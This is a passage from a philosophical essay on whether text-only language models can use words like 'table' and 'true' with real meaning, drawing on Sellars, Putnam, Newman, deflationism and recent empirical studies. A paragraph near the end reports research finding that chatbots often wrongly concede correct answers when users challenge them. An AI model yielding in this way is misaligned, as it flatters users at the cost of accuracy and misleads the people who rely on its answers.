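More recent models have narrowed these gaps. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, from colour and touch to morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better. Many of these models also process images, so the improvement is weak evidence of what text alone can do.

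The results were very different when the models had to produce the associations themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, such as sensory and motor experience or mere verbal association, and compared the proportions for each word with those in people's answers. No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models produced more associated words and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

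Chlapanis and colleagues found that some features inside Google's Gemma models tracked sensory and social content. Strengthening these features made the models list more properties of the corresponding kind. The researchers conclude that models have much of the relevant information but do not draw on it as people do when they write freely.

These experiments concerned words like "justice", so they bear on "table" only indirectly. Unusual associations also aren't mistakes, since a judge and a burglar might list quite different things for "justice" without either misusing the word. The findings suggest that models arrive at their use of a word through a different process from people's, which matters more to a representation-based account than to a criteria-based one.

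### What people born blind know about appearance

People who have never seen talk competently about what things look like, which seems to show that a speaker can manage without some entry moves. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a young girl blind from birth who used "look" and "see" in her own sense. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads. When told she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it, and when told she could now look at it, she explored it all over with her hands.

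Blind adults also know a lot about the appearance of things they rarely touch. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to rank animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Their answers suggested that they had worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was, for example by giving bats the texture of mammals.

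Kim, Bedny and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But they reasoned about colour in the same way. For example, they judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they could explain why. A language model would be unlikely to miss that bananas are yellow, since its training text says so many times. So blind people's knowledge of colour does not seem to be a smaller version of what a model learns from text.

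Kelli's blindness prevents her from making the entry move for the word "table" by sight, but she can still find tables with her hands and put a cup on one. This puts her in a different position from a text-only system. Her word "red" is a fairer comparison with the system's word "table". A person born blind cannot tell by looking that something is red, yet she still uses the word well. This refutes any version of the objection that requires every speaker to make every kind of move with every word.

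The comparison fails because a blind woman who knows that stop signs are red so that drivers will notice them has also crossed roads, heard traffic and perhaps walked into a sign. She can connect "red" to words for which she has entry moves, such as "road", "loud" and "hard". A text-only system has no such words for anything outside text. She can also act on what she says about colour, for example by buying a red scarf, and the shop assistant can correct her about the scarf in her hand. The system receives corrections in writing, about objects that somebody else has in view.

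She also learned from far less language than a language model does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Mandelkern and Linzen's imaginary Izzy, who grew up with nothing but a screen of text, is more like a text-only system, but no one knows what he would learn.

### Relying on other people's eyes and hands

A text-only system might defer to people who have seen tables, as many people defer to experts about elms. That may be enough for its word "table" to be about tables, but it supports the objection's claim about full use, because the system leaves the entry move to others. The system also has to defer about every object and cannot point at any of them, while a person who defers about elms can still point at a tree and ask what it is.

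Text describes much of the looking and handling that using the word "table" correctly involves. Furniture catalogues describe what tables look like, etiquette books explain where the forks go, and removal firms explain how to tilt a table through a narrow door. Experiments on words for colour and space suggest that text preserves quite a lot of the structure of what people perceive. A system that has learned all this can give excellent instructions and spot the mistake in a sentence about pouring a table into a jug. But describing how a table looks only relates words to other words, and when the system first meets an actual table, something has to connect the description to the object. The description makes that connection easier to learn, as a bird book helps someone who has never seen a goldfinch to recognise one, but it doesn't supply the connection itself.

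The missing moves may instead come from the people who use the system. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* applies Sellars's distinctions to language models and concludes that conversation with people supplies the semantics that the model alone lacks. This fits Fenoglio's view that a chatbot's output counts for something only if people take it up. If a woman types that her table wobbles, reads "fold some card under the short leg" and does it, the exchange contains an entry move, an inference and an exit move, but she made the entry and exit moves herself. The exchange shows how a text-only system can be useful to people who have tables, but the system has no more of the practice than it had before.

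### "There is a table here" in four systems

Suppose Nadia has rented a cottage and asks four systems whether there is a table in the kitchen. Each answers, "There is a table here." To see what each answer depends on, imagine that somebody had carried the table out an hour earlier.

A text-only system would have produced the same sentence, because kitchens usually have tables and Nadia's message gave no sign that hers didn't. If she had mentioned eating at the table, the sentence would have followed from her message, but the kitchen would still have influenced it only through her. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) observes that a bare model has no access to an external reality against which its words might be measured. It completes a sentence about Frodo's return to the Shire in the same way as one about Neil Armstrong on the Moon. People know that the Moon is real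 and the Shire is not, but he argues that this difference does not show up in what the model does. The same would be true of sentences about a table in Nadia's kitchen and a table in a novel. Shanahan takes no stand on whether the model's words have meaning. If they have their ordinary meaning, the sentence is true as long as there is a table in the kitchen, even though the system guessed.

A system with image input can receive a photograph. If the table had been removed, the photograph would have been different, and a system that works properly would have given a different answer. This is an entry move, even though Nadia pointed the camera. Photographs of kitchens without tables would help test whether the system is responding to the table or to the cooker and curtains. The system also depends on the angle Nadia chose, and cannot walk round the table to find out whether it is painted card.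 If she asks the system to lay the table, it can only tell her how to do it.

A system with a robot arm as well as a camera can make an exit move. Google DeepMind's RT-2, presented in 2023, is a model of this type. It takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements as tokens, just as it would words. An arm under such a system's control could set a cup on the table. If the table were painted card and the cup fell through, the camera could register the result, and the system would have grounds, independent of anyone's testimony, for withdrawing its sentence about the table. The network alone still only computes tokens, so the network and the arm make the exit move together, much as a person, not her brain, raises a hand. Searle would still deny that the system understood anything, but the objection from missing moves concerned what it could do.

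A system with only text tools, such as web search and email, has no camera or arm. It might find the letting agency's inventory, which lists a kitchen table, or it might email the housekeeper, who would look and reply. If somebody had removed the table, the inventory would probably still list it, but the housekeeper's reply would be different. The system could also ask her to lay the table for four. It is like an agency manager who has never visited the cottage and relies on others to look and to carry things. Nobody doubts that the manager has full use of the word "table", but unlike the system, she has sat at many other tables.

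The line between text tools and a camera is not sharp, because a tool might return the words "table detected" from a program that monitors a camera in the kitchen. The system would then receive only text, yet its answer would depend on the table without any person having looked. Whether this is an entry move depends on how entry moves are defined, and Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are. If the right words need only depend reliably on the thing, the camera program qualifies, and a reliable housekeeper might too. On that view, a system can make an entry move with "table" without pictures, but it needs a working connection to the kitchen when it answers. A text-only system lacks that connection unless Nadia provides it.

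## Whether relations between words can fix what the words are about

A text-only system cannot tell whether there is a table in Nadia's kitchen, but neither can most people who might talk about it, and their word "table" is still about tables. On a representation-based account, the system's word is about tables only if one of its internal states stands for them. Text seems to provide little basis for such a state, because it mostly records how words relate to one another. A defender of the account can argue that these relations are enough, or that text also provides something else.

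### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to a thinker's other concepts. Their example is the postage stamp, which is very roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Anyone who knows this can make sense of stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house or exist only online. Because nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the term refers to cannot determine the concept. They add that people understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which has no possible one.

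Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. A concept without it has less content but still has some. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery connected the concept to others, such as "hydrogen". On this view, a text-only model's "table" lacks some parts of the human concept, such as what tables look like, but still has a meaning.

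Piantadosi and Hill also think that text can teach a model the relations. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to work back from the writing to the concepts, as physicists worked back from the moon's movements to gravity. In 1980 Norman Packard and colleagues showed that a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often arranges parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. These analogies show that data can reveal more than they seem to contain, but whether text reveals concepts in this way is an empirical question. Piantadosi and Hill take the models' success at tasks such as answering factual questions as evidence that it does to some extent.

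Their argument is good for "perpetual motion machine", and it makes a plausible case that "justice" means something when a text-only model uses it. But they also claim that having the right relations allows a thinker to determine what a concept refers to, which is much harder to defend for "table".

### Four words and four places

Suppose a learner has four words, "north", "east", "south" and "west", and knows only which are neighbours. North is next to east, east to south, south to west, and west to north, so the words form a ring. The learner has to match the words to the four edges of a map, where two edges are neighbours if they meet at a corner.

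"North" can go on any of the four edges. "East" must then go on one of the two edges next to it. "South" has to be next to "east", and only one such edge is free, so "west" takes the last one. That gives 4 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 8 ways to match the words to the edges while preserving every relation:

| | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | east | south | west |
| 2 | west | north | east | south |
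| 3 | south | west | north | east |
| 4 | east | south | west | north |
| 5 | north | west | south | east |
| 6 | east | north | west | south |
| 7 | south | east | north | west |
| 8 | west | south | east | north |

The first row is the usual layout of a map. The next three rows rotate it, and the last four are mirror images. A learner who says that east and west are opposite will be right in all eight rows, so neither we nor the learner can work out from such remarks which edge "north" names.

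### Newman and Putnam

In the example, we assumed that "neighbour" already stood for meeting at a corner, but we also need to explain what that word refers to. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman argued that if we say only that *some* relation among things has a certain structure, we say almost nothing about them except how many there are.

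One matching that is not in the table puts north at the top, south on the right, east at the bottom and west on the left. North is then opposite east, so the matching fails if neighbours must meet at a corner. But we can define another relation that holds only between top and bottom, bottom and right, right and left, and left and top. This relation also forms a ring, and the new matching preserves it. Four edges can be arranged in a ring in three ways, and each allows eight matchings, so each of the 24 possible matchings preserves one of these relations. The same is true of any four things, not just edges, because any four things can be arranged in a ring.

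Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), goes further by starting from every sentence that is true. Imagine a rule π that swaps objects around, sending each thing x to some thing π(x), with no two things going to the same place. Now reinterpret all the words together:

- "table" applies to π(x) exactly when x is a table;
- "on" holds between π(x) and π(y) exactly when x is on y;
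- every other word changes in the same way.

If the rule sends a cup to a lighthouse and the table under it to a cloud, then "the cup is on the table" is now about the lighthouse and the cloud. The sentence is still true, because the new "on" holds between the lighthouse and the cloud exactly when the cup is on the table. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too, so even a complete list of true sentences doesn't determine whether "table" is about tables.

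Putnam's argument applies to people as much as to models. When people say "table", they are plainly not talking about clouds, so something other than the sentences they accept must determine what the word is about. A text-only model may or may not have whatever that is.

### What could rule out the wrong assignments

Real vocabularies are far less symmetrical than a ring. English speakers also write that the sun rises in the east and that the pole star is in the north, and very few rearrangements of the words preserve thousands of such relations. There is evidence that the structure these relations form is distinctive. Piantadosi and Hill cite 2017 work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who aligned the word vectors of different languages and translated between them without being given any pairs of matching words. This could not have worked if vocabularies were as symmetrical as the ring.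 But the method matched words only with other words, and people living in the same world wrote both sets of texts.

If someone tells the learner that "north" goes at the top, only two of the eight matchings remain, rows 1 and 5. Learning where "east" goes then shows which of the two is right, but learning where "south" goes doesn't help, because it is at the bottom in both rows. So a system might need only a small, well-chosen part of its vocabulary tied to the world.

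These two replies solve the problem with the ring but not the ones Newman and Putnam raised. If "neighbour" may stand for any relation, fixing what "north" and "east" refer to still leaves "south" and "west" interchangeable, and in a large vocabulary, fixing two words leaves nearly all the others open. Answering Newman and Putnam requires something that picks out the relations as well. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that some groups of things are more natural than others and that words refer to the natural groups where they can. Tables are not a very natural group by the standards of physics, but they are far more natural than whatever Putnam's rule puts in their place.

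Causes might also fix what words are about, since tables, and not clouds, led people to say "table". Putnam objected that "cause" is itself a word, which his rule can reinterpret like any other. The usual answer is that causes themselves fix reference, whether or not anyone has a theory about them. This seems right, but it means that the history connecting words to the world, rather than relations between words, settles what the words are about. A text-only system can have that history only through its text.

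### Matching words to colours, directions and pictures

Researchers have tested how closely the structure models learn from text resembles the structure of what the text describes. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' vectors for colour words with a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

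Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then tested the idea of fixed points in a 2022 paper. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few examples linking words to places in a small grid, drawn in text, and checked whether the models could handle related words. A model might see what "left" meant in the grid and have to work out "right". For colours, the models had to match words with numerical codes; Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "cyan" and [0, 100, 100]. The smaller models struggled, but the largest one extended the mapping to some words it had seen no examples of. To check that the models were not just repeating familiar pairings, Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids and the colour space, which changes what each word maps to but preserves the relations between the words.

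These models are now several generations old, so we can learn little about current ones from their failures. Their successes support the reply about fixed points, but the "world" consisted of text, in the form of character grids and colour codes that a text-only system can read. People who could see colours and directions also supplied the examples. Piantadosi and Hill reasonably infer that the models already had the right relations, but because people had to supply the fixed points, the results don't show that the models had any of their own.

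Pictures avoid the first problem. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the world. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to separately trained vision models, then checked whether items that one model represented as similar were also similar for the other. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest agreement was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the two models give every item the same nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

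In 2025 Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried something very close to the ring puzzle. They matched categories of images to words using only the distances within a vision model and within a language model, with no paired examples. This worked for many small sets of categories, which is good evidence that real structure can be lopsided enough to identify its parts. But they had a method for finding sets that were likely to match, so the result does not show that this would work for a whole vocabulary. It also does not answer Newman's point, because the researchers decided in advance that similarity between words should correspond to similarity between images.

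### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't rely on relations between words. They think such relations might fix the meaning of "and", which stands for nothing in the world, but that for most words they only tie one representation to another. Their argument, which appeared in its final form in February 2026, turns on the history of a model's internal states:

1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.
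2. A state has this function if selection or learning kept it because it carried the information.
3. People's dealings with the world shaped the text that models learn from, so a model's states can carry information about the world.
4. Training on human feedback keeps states that help a model give accurate answers.
5. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.
6. So some of the model's states have the function of carrying information about the world, and both these states and the words they help to produce are about it.

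The third step is easier to defend. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in the chain that passes such knowledge on. Text also preserves some of the world's order more directly, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's coming, seeing and conquering in the order they happened.

The steps about function are more controversial. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and that success at this depends only on text. But a system can have a further function that it performs through the first. In their simplified case, judges compare pairs of answers purely for truth, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Suppose a user asks whether a hot pan will mark a wooden table, and the judges prefer "yes, use a mat" to "no,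 wood is not affected by heat". If a state that carried information about heat and wood helped produce the better answer, training will tend to preserve it, and by step 2 it has the function of carrying that information. A model can have such states and still make mistakes.

It is less clear that training selects for truth, because the judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If most of them think snakes are slimy, training will favour the answer that snakes are slimy, so the states could equally have the function of tracking what judges accept. The toad raised the same difficulty, since its detector could be for food or for small, dark, moving objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided for philosophers to press a scientific theory of representation on which content is the right one. That may be fair for the toad, whose behaviour we can explain either way. But the argument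 about text-only models was meant to show whether their states are about tables or about what people say about tables.

The best reply is that judges' approval helped to select these states mainly because the judges were usually right. Where their beliefs are false, the training fails by its own standard of accuracy. This makes it plausible that the states have the function of tracking the world for ordinary facts about tables, which judges know well, but less plausible for subjects on which judges are often mistaken. The problem does not arise in the same way when a program checks the model's answers, as in training on mathematics and code, because whether code runs does not depend on anyone's opinion. But that training concerns numbers and programs, so it has little bearing on whether the model's states track facts about tables.

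Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in a great many ways, so a network with limited capacity may predict text better by representing the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which learned to track the board from lists of moves. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most conversation lacks the fixed rules of a game.

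### Why history matters so much

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, on their view, an untrained network's states would not be about anything even if its random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a finished chatbot. The network would produce the same sentences as the chatbot, but none of its states would have been kept for carrying information. If someone then trained it, its states could quite soon begin to acquire content.

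Piantadosi and Hill would have to disagree, because the internal states of the two networks would relate to one another in the same way. They hold that nobody can tell what a model means from its training data or architecture, and that we have to look at these relations instead. The disagreement matters for verification because probing the networks, or changing the same activation in each, would also give the same result in both. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, such experiments can find a state and show what it does, but determining its content also requires a record of how it got there.

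Grindrod objects that training on feedback is a fairly marginal stage and not what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything, as many simple animals show. The reply is sound, but it is still odd that a state might respond to the same inputs and have the same effects before and after this training, but be about tables only afterwards.

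### Why images are neither necessary nor sufficient

If the argument works for a text-only model, images are not necessary for a model's words to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that images are sufficient, using the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Because its training rewarded only correct matches, they doubt that its states acquired the function of tracking anything beyond the match between picture and caption.

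This fits poorly with their argument about prediction. A photograph of a table and the caption "a wooden table" go together because of the table, so a model could match them well by representing what they have in common. If predicting moves can give a state the function of tracking an Othello board, it is unclear why matching captions to photographs could not give one the function of tracking tables.

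Their point about bodies is more convincing. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps the robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Whether its word "table" is about tables therefore depends on the same things as before it was connected to the robot. RT-2 is different because its developers trained the network itself to produce successful movements. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now models of this second kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training keeps some internal states because they help the system produce a certain result.

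They also raise the possibility that models' states have content that does not match human concepts. A state might track a feature of the world that is useful for prediction but that people have no word for. If so, a model could have grounded states without having one for tables.

### Borrowed connections

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the argument because of what the training selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world itself selects the states that detect flies. A language model's training instead selects for text that judges find acceptable. The judges know the world, but the model receives only a score for its text, so Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from theirs. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from February 2026.)

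He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a model that learned about fire from text doesn't change when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers on Mars who brought a language model from Earth. For them, "outside" soon means a deadly near-vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

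The example shows that the model is out of date and can't find this out by itself, not that its words are about nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but such a map is still a map of Earth, which is why the settlers can't use it. Coupling also cannot be necessary for every word, because people can refer to Aristotle although nobody alive is coupled to him. Cojocariu can answer that people are coupled to *something*, and that their other words build on this, as the blind woman's "red" builds on "road" and "loud". Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world a substantial difference from the biological case, but they deny that it prevents reference.

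In December 2025, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argued that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they exploit content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On one, the person consults reliable human writing and interprets it. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

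P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that every claim the person takes from the model's output is one that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from the writing. Anything else counts as a hallucination. For example, if the model's answer is that all tables have four legs, but according to reliable sources only most do, the extra claim is one that a well-informed person could not have drawn from those sources. Because the standard is what people could conclude, a hallucination can happen to be true, and a sound answer can be false if the human sources were wrong.

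The formalism describes precisely how the model depends on people, but it does not prove that the model's words lack reference of their own. Floridi and colleagues give people a direct link to the world, called experience, and give the model none. They also treat the model's output as making claims only once a user interprets it. Both choices describe a text-only system's situation fairly, but Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the first and reject the second, because the two sides disagree about whether the output is already about tables before the user reads it.

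If solving the problem requires direct access to the world, a text-only model has not solved it, but neither has a person who knows uranium only from books. Relying on people's earlier contact with tables may solve it if the only requirement is that a model's state be about tables independently of any interpreter. Whether it does depends on whether training kept the state because it tracked tables or because it tracked what people write about them, and nobody has yet shown which is true for most states in most models.

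## The word "true": what its use in language amounts to

A text-only system has trouble with the word "table" because tables are not made of text. The word "true" applies to sentences, or to what sentences express, and a text-only system has plenty of those. According to a family of theories called deflationism, using "true" correctly takes little more than making the right inferences from one sentence to another. If that is right, a system that could never handle a table might still learn everything there is to learn about using the word "true".

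### The truth schema

Older theories try to say what all truths have in common, such as correspondence to the facts or membership of a consistent set of beliefs. Deflationists think there is nothing of this kind to find. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains, they hold that the instances of a simple schema say everything significant about truth:

"p" is true if and only if p

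Any declarative sentence can replace p in the schema "'p' is true if and only if p". For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left side mentions the words "snow is white", and the right side uses them to talk about snow. Gottlob Frege remarked in 1918 that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "it is true that I smell the scent of violets".

It is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains the first fact and physics explains the second, but no single explanation covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares being true with being a game. Mammals are all mammals because they share an ancestry, but nothing similar explains why chess and catch are both games. If truth is like this, true statements have no common feature that explains why they are all true.

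If "it is true that snow is white" means no more than "snow is white", why do we need the word "true"? The usual answer is that it lets us generalise. Suppose Jones thinks that Smith is never wrong. Without "true", he would have to say "if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs", and so on for every remark Smith might make. He can't shorten the list to "whatever Smith says, then it", because that isn't a sentence. With "true", he can say "everything Smith says is true".

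A text-only system can make all of the following moves:

- from "'The shop is shut' is true" to "the shop is shut", and back again;
- from "everything Smith says is true" and "Smith says that birds are dinosaurs" to "birds are dinosaurs";
- from "Smith says that the shop is open" and "the shop is shut" to "not everything Smith says is true";
- from "either Ann's answer or Ben's is true" and "Ann's answer is false" to "Ben's answer is true", without knowing what Ben's answer was.

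In Sellars's terms, these are moves within language. The system can even find what "true" applies to, since it can pick out the second sentence of a letter as easily as it can recognise a sonnet, but it often can't tell whether that sentence is true.

The schema needs some exceptions. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The schema then gives "L is true if and only if L is not true", which is a contradiction. Philosophers disagree about how to avoid it, but a text-only system can state the puzzle as easily as anyone else, because it involves only sentences.

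Deflationists also disagree about whether the schema applies to sentences or to propositions, which are what sentences express. The difference matters when two people use the same words differently, as Canadians and Britons do with "boot". A person can use the schema to move from a quoted sentence to a claim about the world only if she already understands the sentence as its speaker does. If a system's words meant nothing, it could use the schema only as a rule for adding and removing quotation marks.

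### What "true" adds to a sentence about a table

When Nadia asked about her rented kitchen, the text-only system answered "There is a table here". Suppose she asks whether that is true, and it replies "It is true that there is a table here". By the schema, this reply is correct in the same circumstances as the first. Its word "table" needs the same connection to tables, and the system still has no access to the kitchen. So adding "It is true that" leaves the sentence's grounding unchanged.

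This can also work in the system's favour. If a system answers from a photograph of the kitchen, its "it is true that there is a table here" depends on the kitchen too. If a text-only system has a poem in its input and counts the lines correctly, "it is true that this poem has fourteen lines" is as well grounded as the count. Whether a model's word "true" is grounded therefore depends on the subject.

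Generalisations pass on grounding less obviously. Nadia might say that everything in the letting agency's inventory is true, even though she hasn't read it. Whether she is right depends on the inventory and the cottage, and the inventory may contain words she doesn't know. A text-only system can endorse the inventory in the same way, but any connection between its endorsement and the furniture depends on the clerk who wrote the list.

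In conversation, "yes, that is true" often suggests that the speaker has checked. If Nadia had asked the housekeeper her question, the housekeeper might have gone back to look, and that second look would have given Nadia good reason to be reassured. A chatbot's answer may also add something, but only if the chatbot searches for evidence before it replies instead of just generating another sentence.

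### What "true" means and how people tell what is true

If the schema is right, the criteria for calling "there is a table here" true are the criteria for saying that there is a table here, and "true" has no criteria of its own. To find out whether a statement is true, people look into kitchens, check proofs or consult records, depending on the subject, and it is easy to mistake one of these methods for the meaning of "true". Bertrand Russell made this point against William James in 1908 with the example of a library catalogue. The catalogue is a good way to find out whether the library has a book, but "the library has this book" doesn't mean the same as "the catalogue lists this book".

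A claim can be widely accepted and justified without being true. Many people believe the myth that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) cites research showing that the myth appears in text substantially more often than the correct claim that people use the whole brain. Suppose Rosa learns the myth from a normally reliable school textbook, and everyone she knows believes it. Her claim is generally accepted, and she is justified in making it, but it is false. Her brother rejects it only because he distrusts round numbers. He is right, though he has no good reason and nobody agrees with him.

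We can use the schema to test whether another expression means the same as "true". "Generally accepted" fails, because substituting it for "true" would imply that if most people accept that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then humans do use only 10 per cent. "Justified" also fails, because Rosa is justified but wrong. A claim can also be true without anyone being justified in making it. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so one of those two claims is true, but nobody is justified in making either.

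A text-only system learns from a record of what people accept and the reasons they give. It might make every inference with "true" correctly and still write that the myth is true. That would be a mistake about brains, like Rosa's, and would not show that the system had misunderstood "true".

### Dummett and the point of winning

*Truth Conditions and Criteria* (Scruton and Wright, 1976) took up the contrast between truth conditions and assertibility conditions in response to Michael Dummett, who spent much of his career on it. In his 1959 paper "Truth", Dummett argued that the schema leaves out the point of having the word. He compared truth with winning a game. Someone could learn which final positions in chess count as wins for White and which for Black without learning that the players are trying to win. Dummett imagined a variant with the same permitted moves and the same classification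 of positions, but in which each player tries to be checkmated, which makes it a completely different game. Similarly, someone could learn when each sentence counts as true without realising that people who make statements aim to make true ones.

A deflationist can reply that "true" is more like "checkmate" than like "win". A chess book can define checkmate first and then say that each player tries to achieve it. In the same way, the schema could give the meaning of "true", and a separate account of assertion could add that people try to assert what is true. Separating the two seems fair, but the deflationist then concedes to Dummett that someone who knew only the schema would not understand what people are doing when they argue about whether something is true.

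Dummett also saw that the schema can't explain both "true" and the meaning of other sentences. If we try to teach someone what "snow is white" means by telling her when it is true, she must already know what "true" means. But the schema explains "true" only to people who already understand "snow is white". Deflationists must therefore explain the meaning of such sentences in another way, perhaps through their use. So mastery of "true" can't connect a model's word "table" to tables.

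### Price's community without a norm of truth

Huw Price, in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), argued that people's use of "true" depends on a norm that the schema does not supply. He distinguished three norms for asserting that p:

- Sincerity: it is incorrect to assert that p if you do not believe that p.
- Justification: it is incorrect to assert that p if you lack adequate grounds for it.
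- Truth: it is incorrect to assert that p if it is not the case that p.

Price imagined a community with norms of sincerity and justification but no norm of truth. Its members criticise one another for lying and for careless thinking. But when two sincere, well-supported opinions conflict, they see nothing to resolve, as when one diner orders fish and another orders lamb. If Rosa lived there, she could hear a neuroscientist deny the myth without concluding that one of them was mistaken. Price thought that the norm of truth provides the missing friction. It leads people to treat a disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, which gives them a reason to argue until they find out who. A word that obeyed the schema would not provide this friction, because the members would say "that's true" only to register that they shared an opinion.

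Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that instances of the norm of truth can be stated without the word "true". One instance is that it is incorrect to assert that snow is white if snow is not white. We need "true" only to state all the instances at once, which is what deflationists say the word is for. On this view, Price has discovered something about assertion, and the schema is still a complete account of "true". Horwich's answer explains how we can state the norm but not why people hold one another to it, which was what interested Price. Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, since neither thinks that truth has a hidden nature.

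According to Knowles (2026), Richard Rorty agreed that truth can't be reduced to justification or usefulness but denied that it is a norm or goal of inquiry. He argued that someone who wants to know whether a belief is true can only look for better reasons for it, which is also how she would find out whether it is justified. This is plausible for one person thinking alone, but less so for Rosa and the neuroscientist, who need some reason to pool their evidence even though each might be justified by the evidence they already have.

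Shapiro (2024), in *Truth's dialectical role*, accepts that we need to understand what "true" does in conversation. Price holds that speakers use the word to express approval or disapproval of what others assert, but Shapiro, starting from Brandom's account of assertion, argues that speakers use it to acknowledge or reject one another's authority. He thinks that on this account Price's main objection to deflationism no longer follows. So philosophers who look beyond the schema to the practice of assertion don't all conclude that deflationism is wrong.

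### Whether a model's use of "true" shows the further norm

Language models learn from people who have a norm of truth. These people write "no, that's wrong", take back what they said and complain that someone misled them. Price's imaginary community would write such things much less often. A model trained on ordinary text therefore learns more about "true" than the schema states. Similarly, a list of winning chess positions leaves out the players' aim, but records of their games reveal it. A network trained to predict moves from records of ordinary chess would tend to play towards checkmating its opponent, and one trained on records of Dummett's variant would tend to play towards being checkmated.

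It is harder to tell whether the model has the norm or only reproduces the behaviour of people who have it. One test is whether it keeps a correct answer when a user disagrees. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that chatbots often wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned their answers. Giving in ends the disagreement without finding out who was right, so it is evidence against the model having the norm. But people who have the norm also give in to their bosses, and a model might stand firm only because its training rewarded firmness.

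A deflationist can decide whether the model has mastered "true" without settling this. For the deflationist, the model has mastered the word if it handles the schema and the generalisations, and whether it tries to get things right is a question about its assertions, if it makes any. Someone who agrees with Price will say that a model without the norm has learned only part of the word's use. Either way, people already apply the norm to what models write. The customer whose table collapsed under 60 kilos complained that the chatbot's sentence was false, and she would have made the same complaint if the sentence had been sincere and well supported.

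### Truth as what human feedback rewards

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose a consensus theory of truth for chatbots. They argue that a text-only model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its text and feedback. If someone replaced "apples are red" with "apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training data, the model would probably come to "believe" the new sentence. They conclude that truth for such a model is something it and people establish by interacting, and that it can't consist in correspondence with the world.

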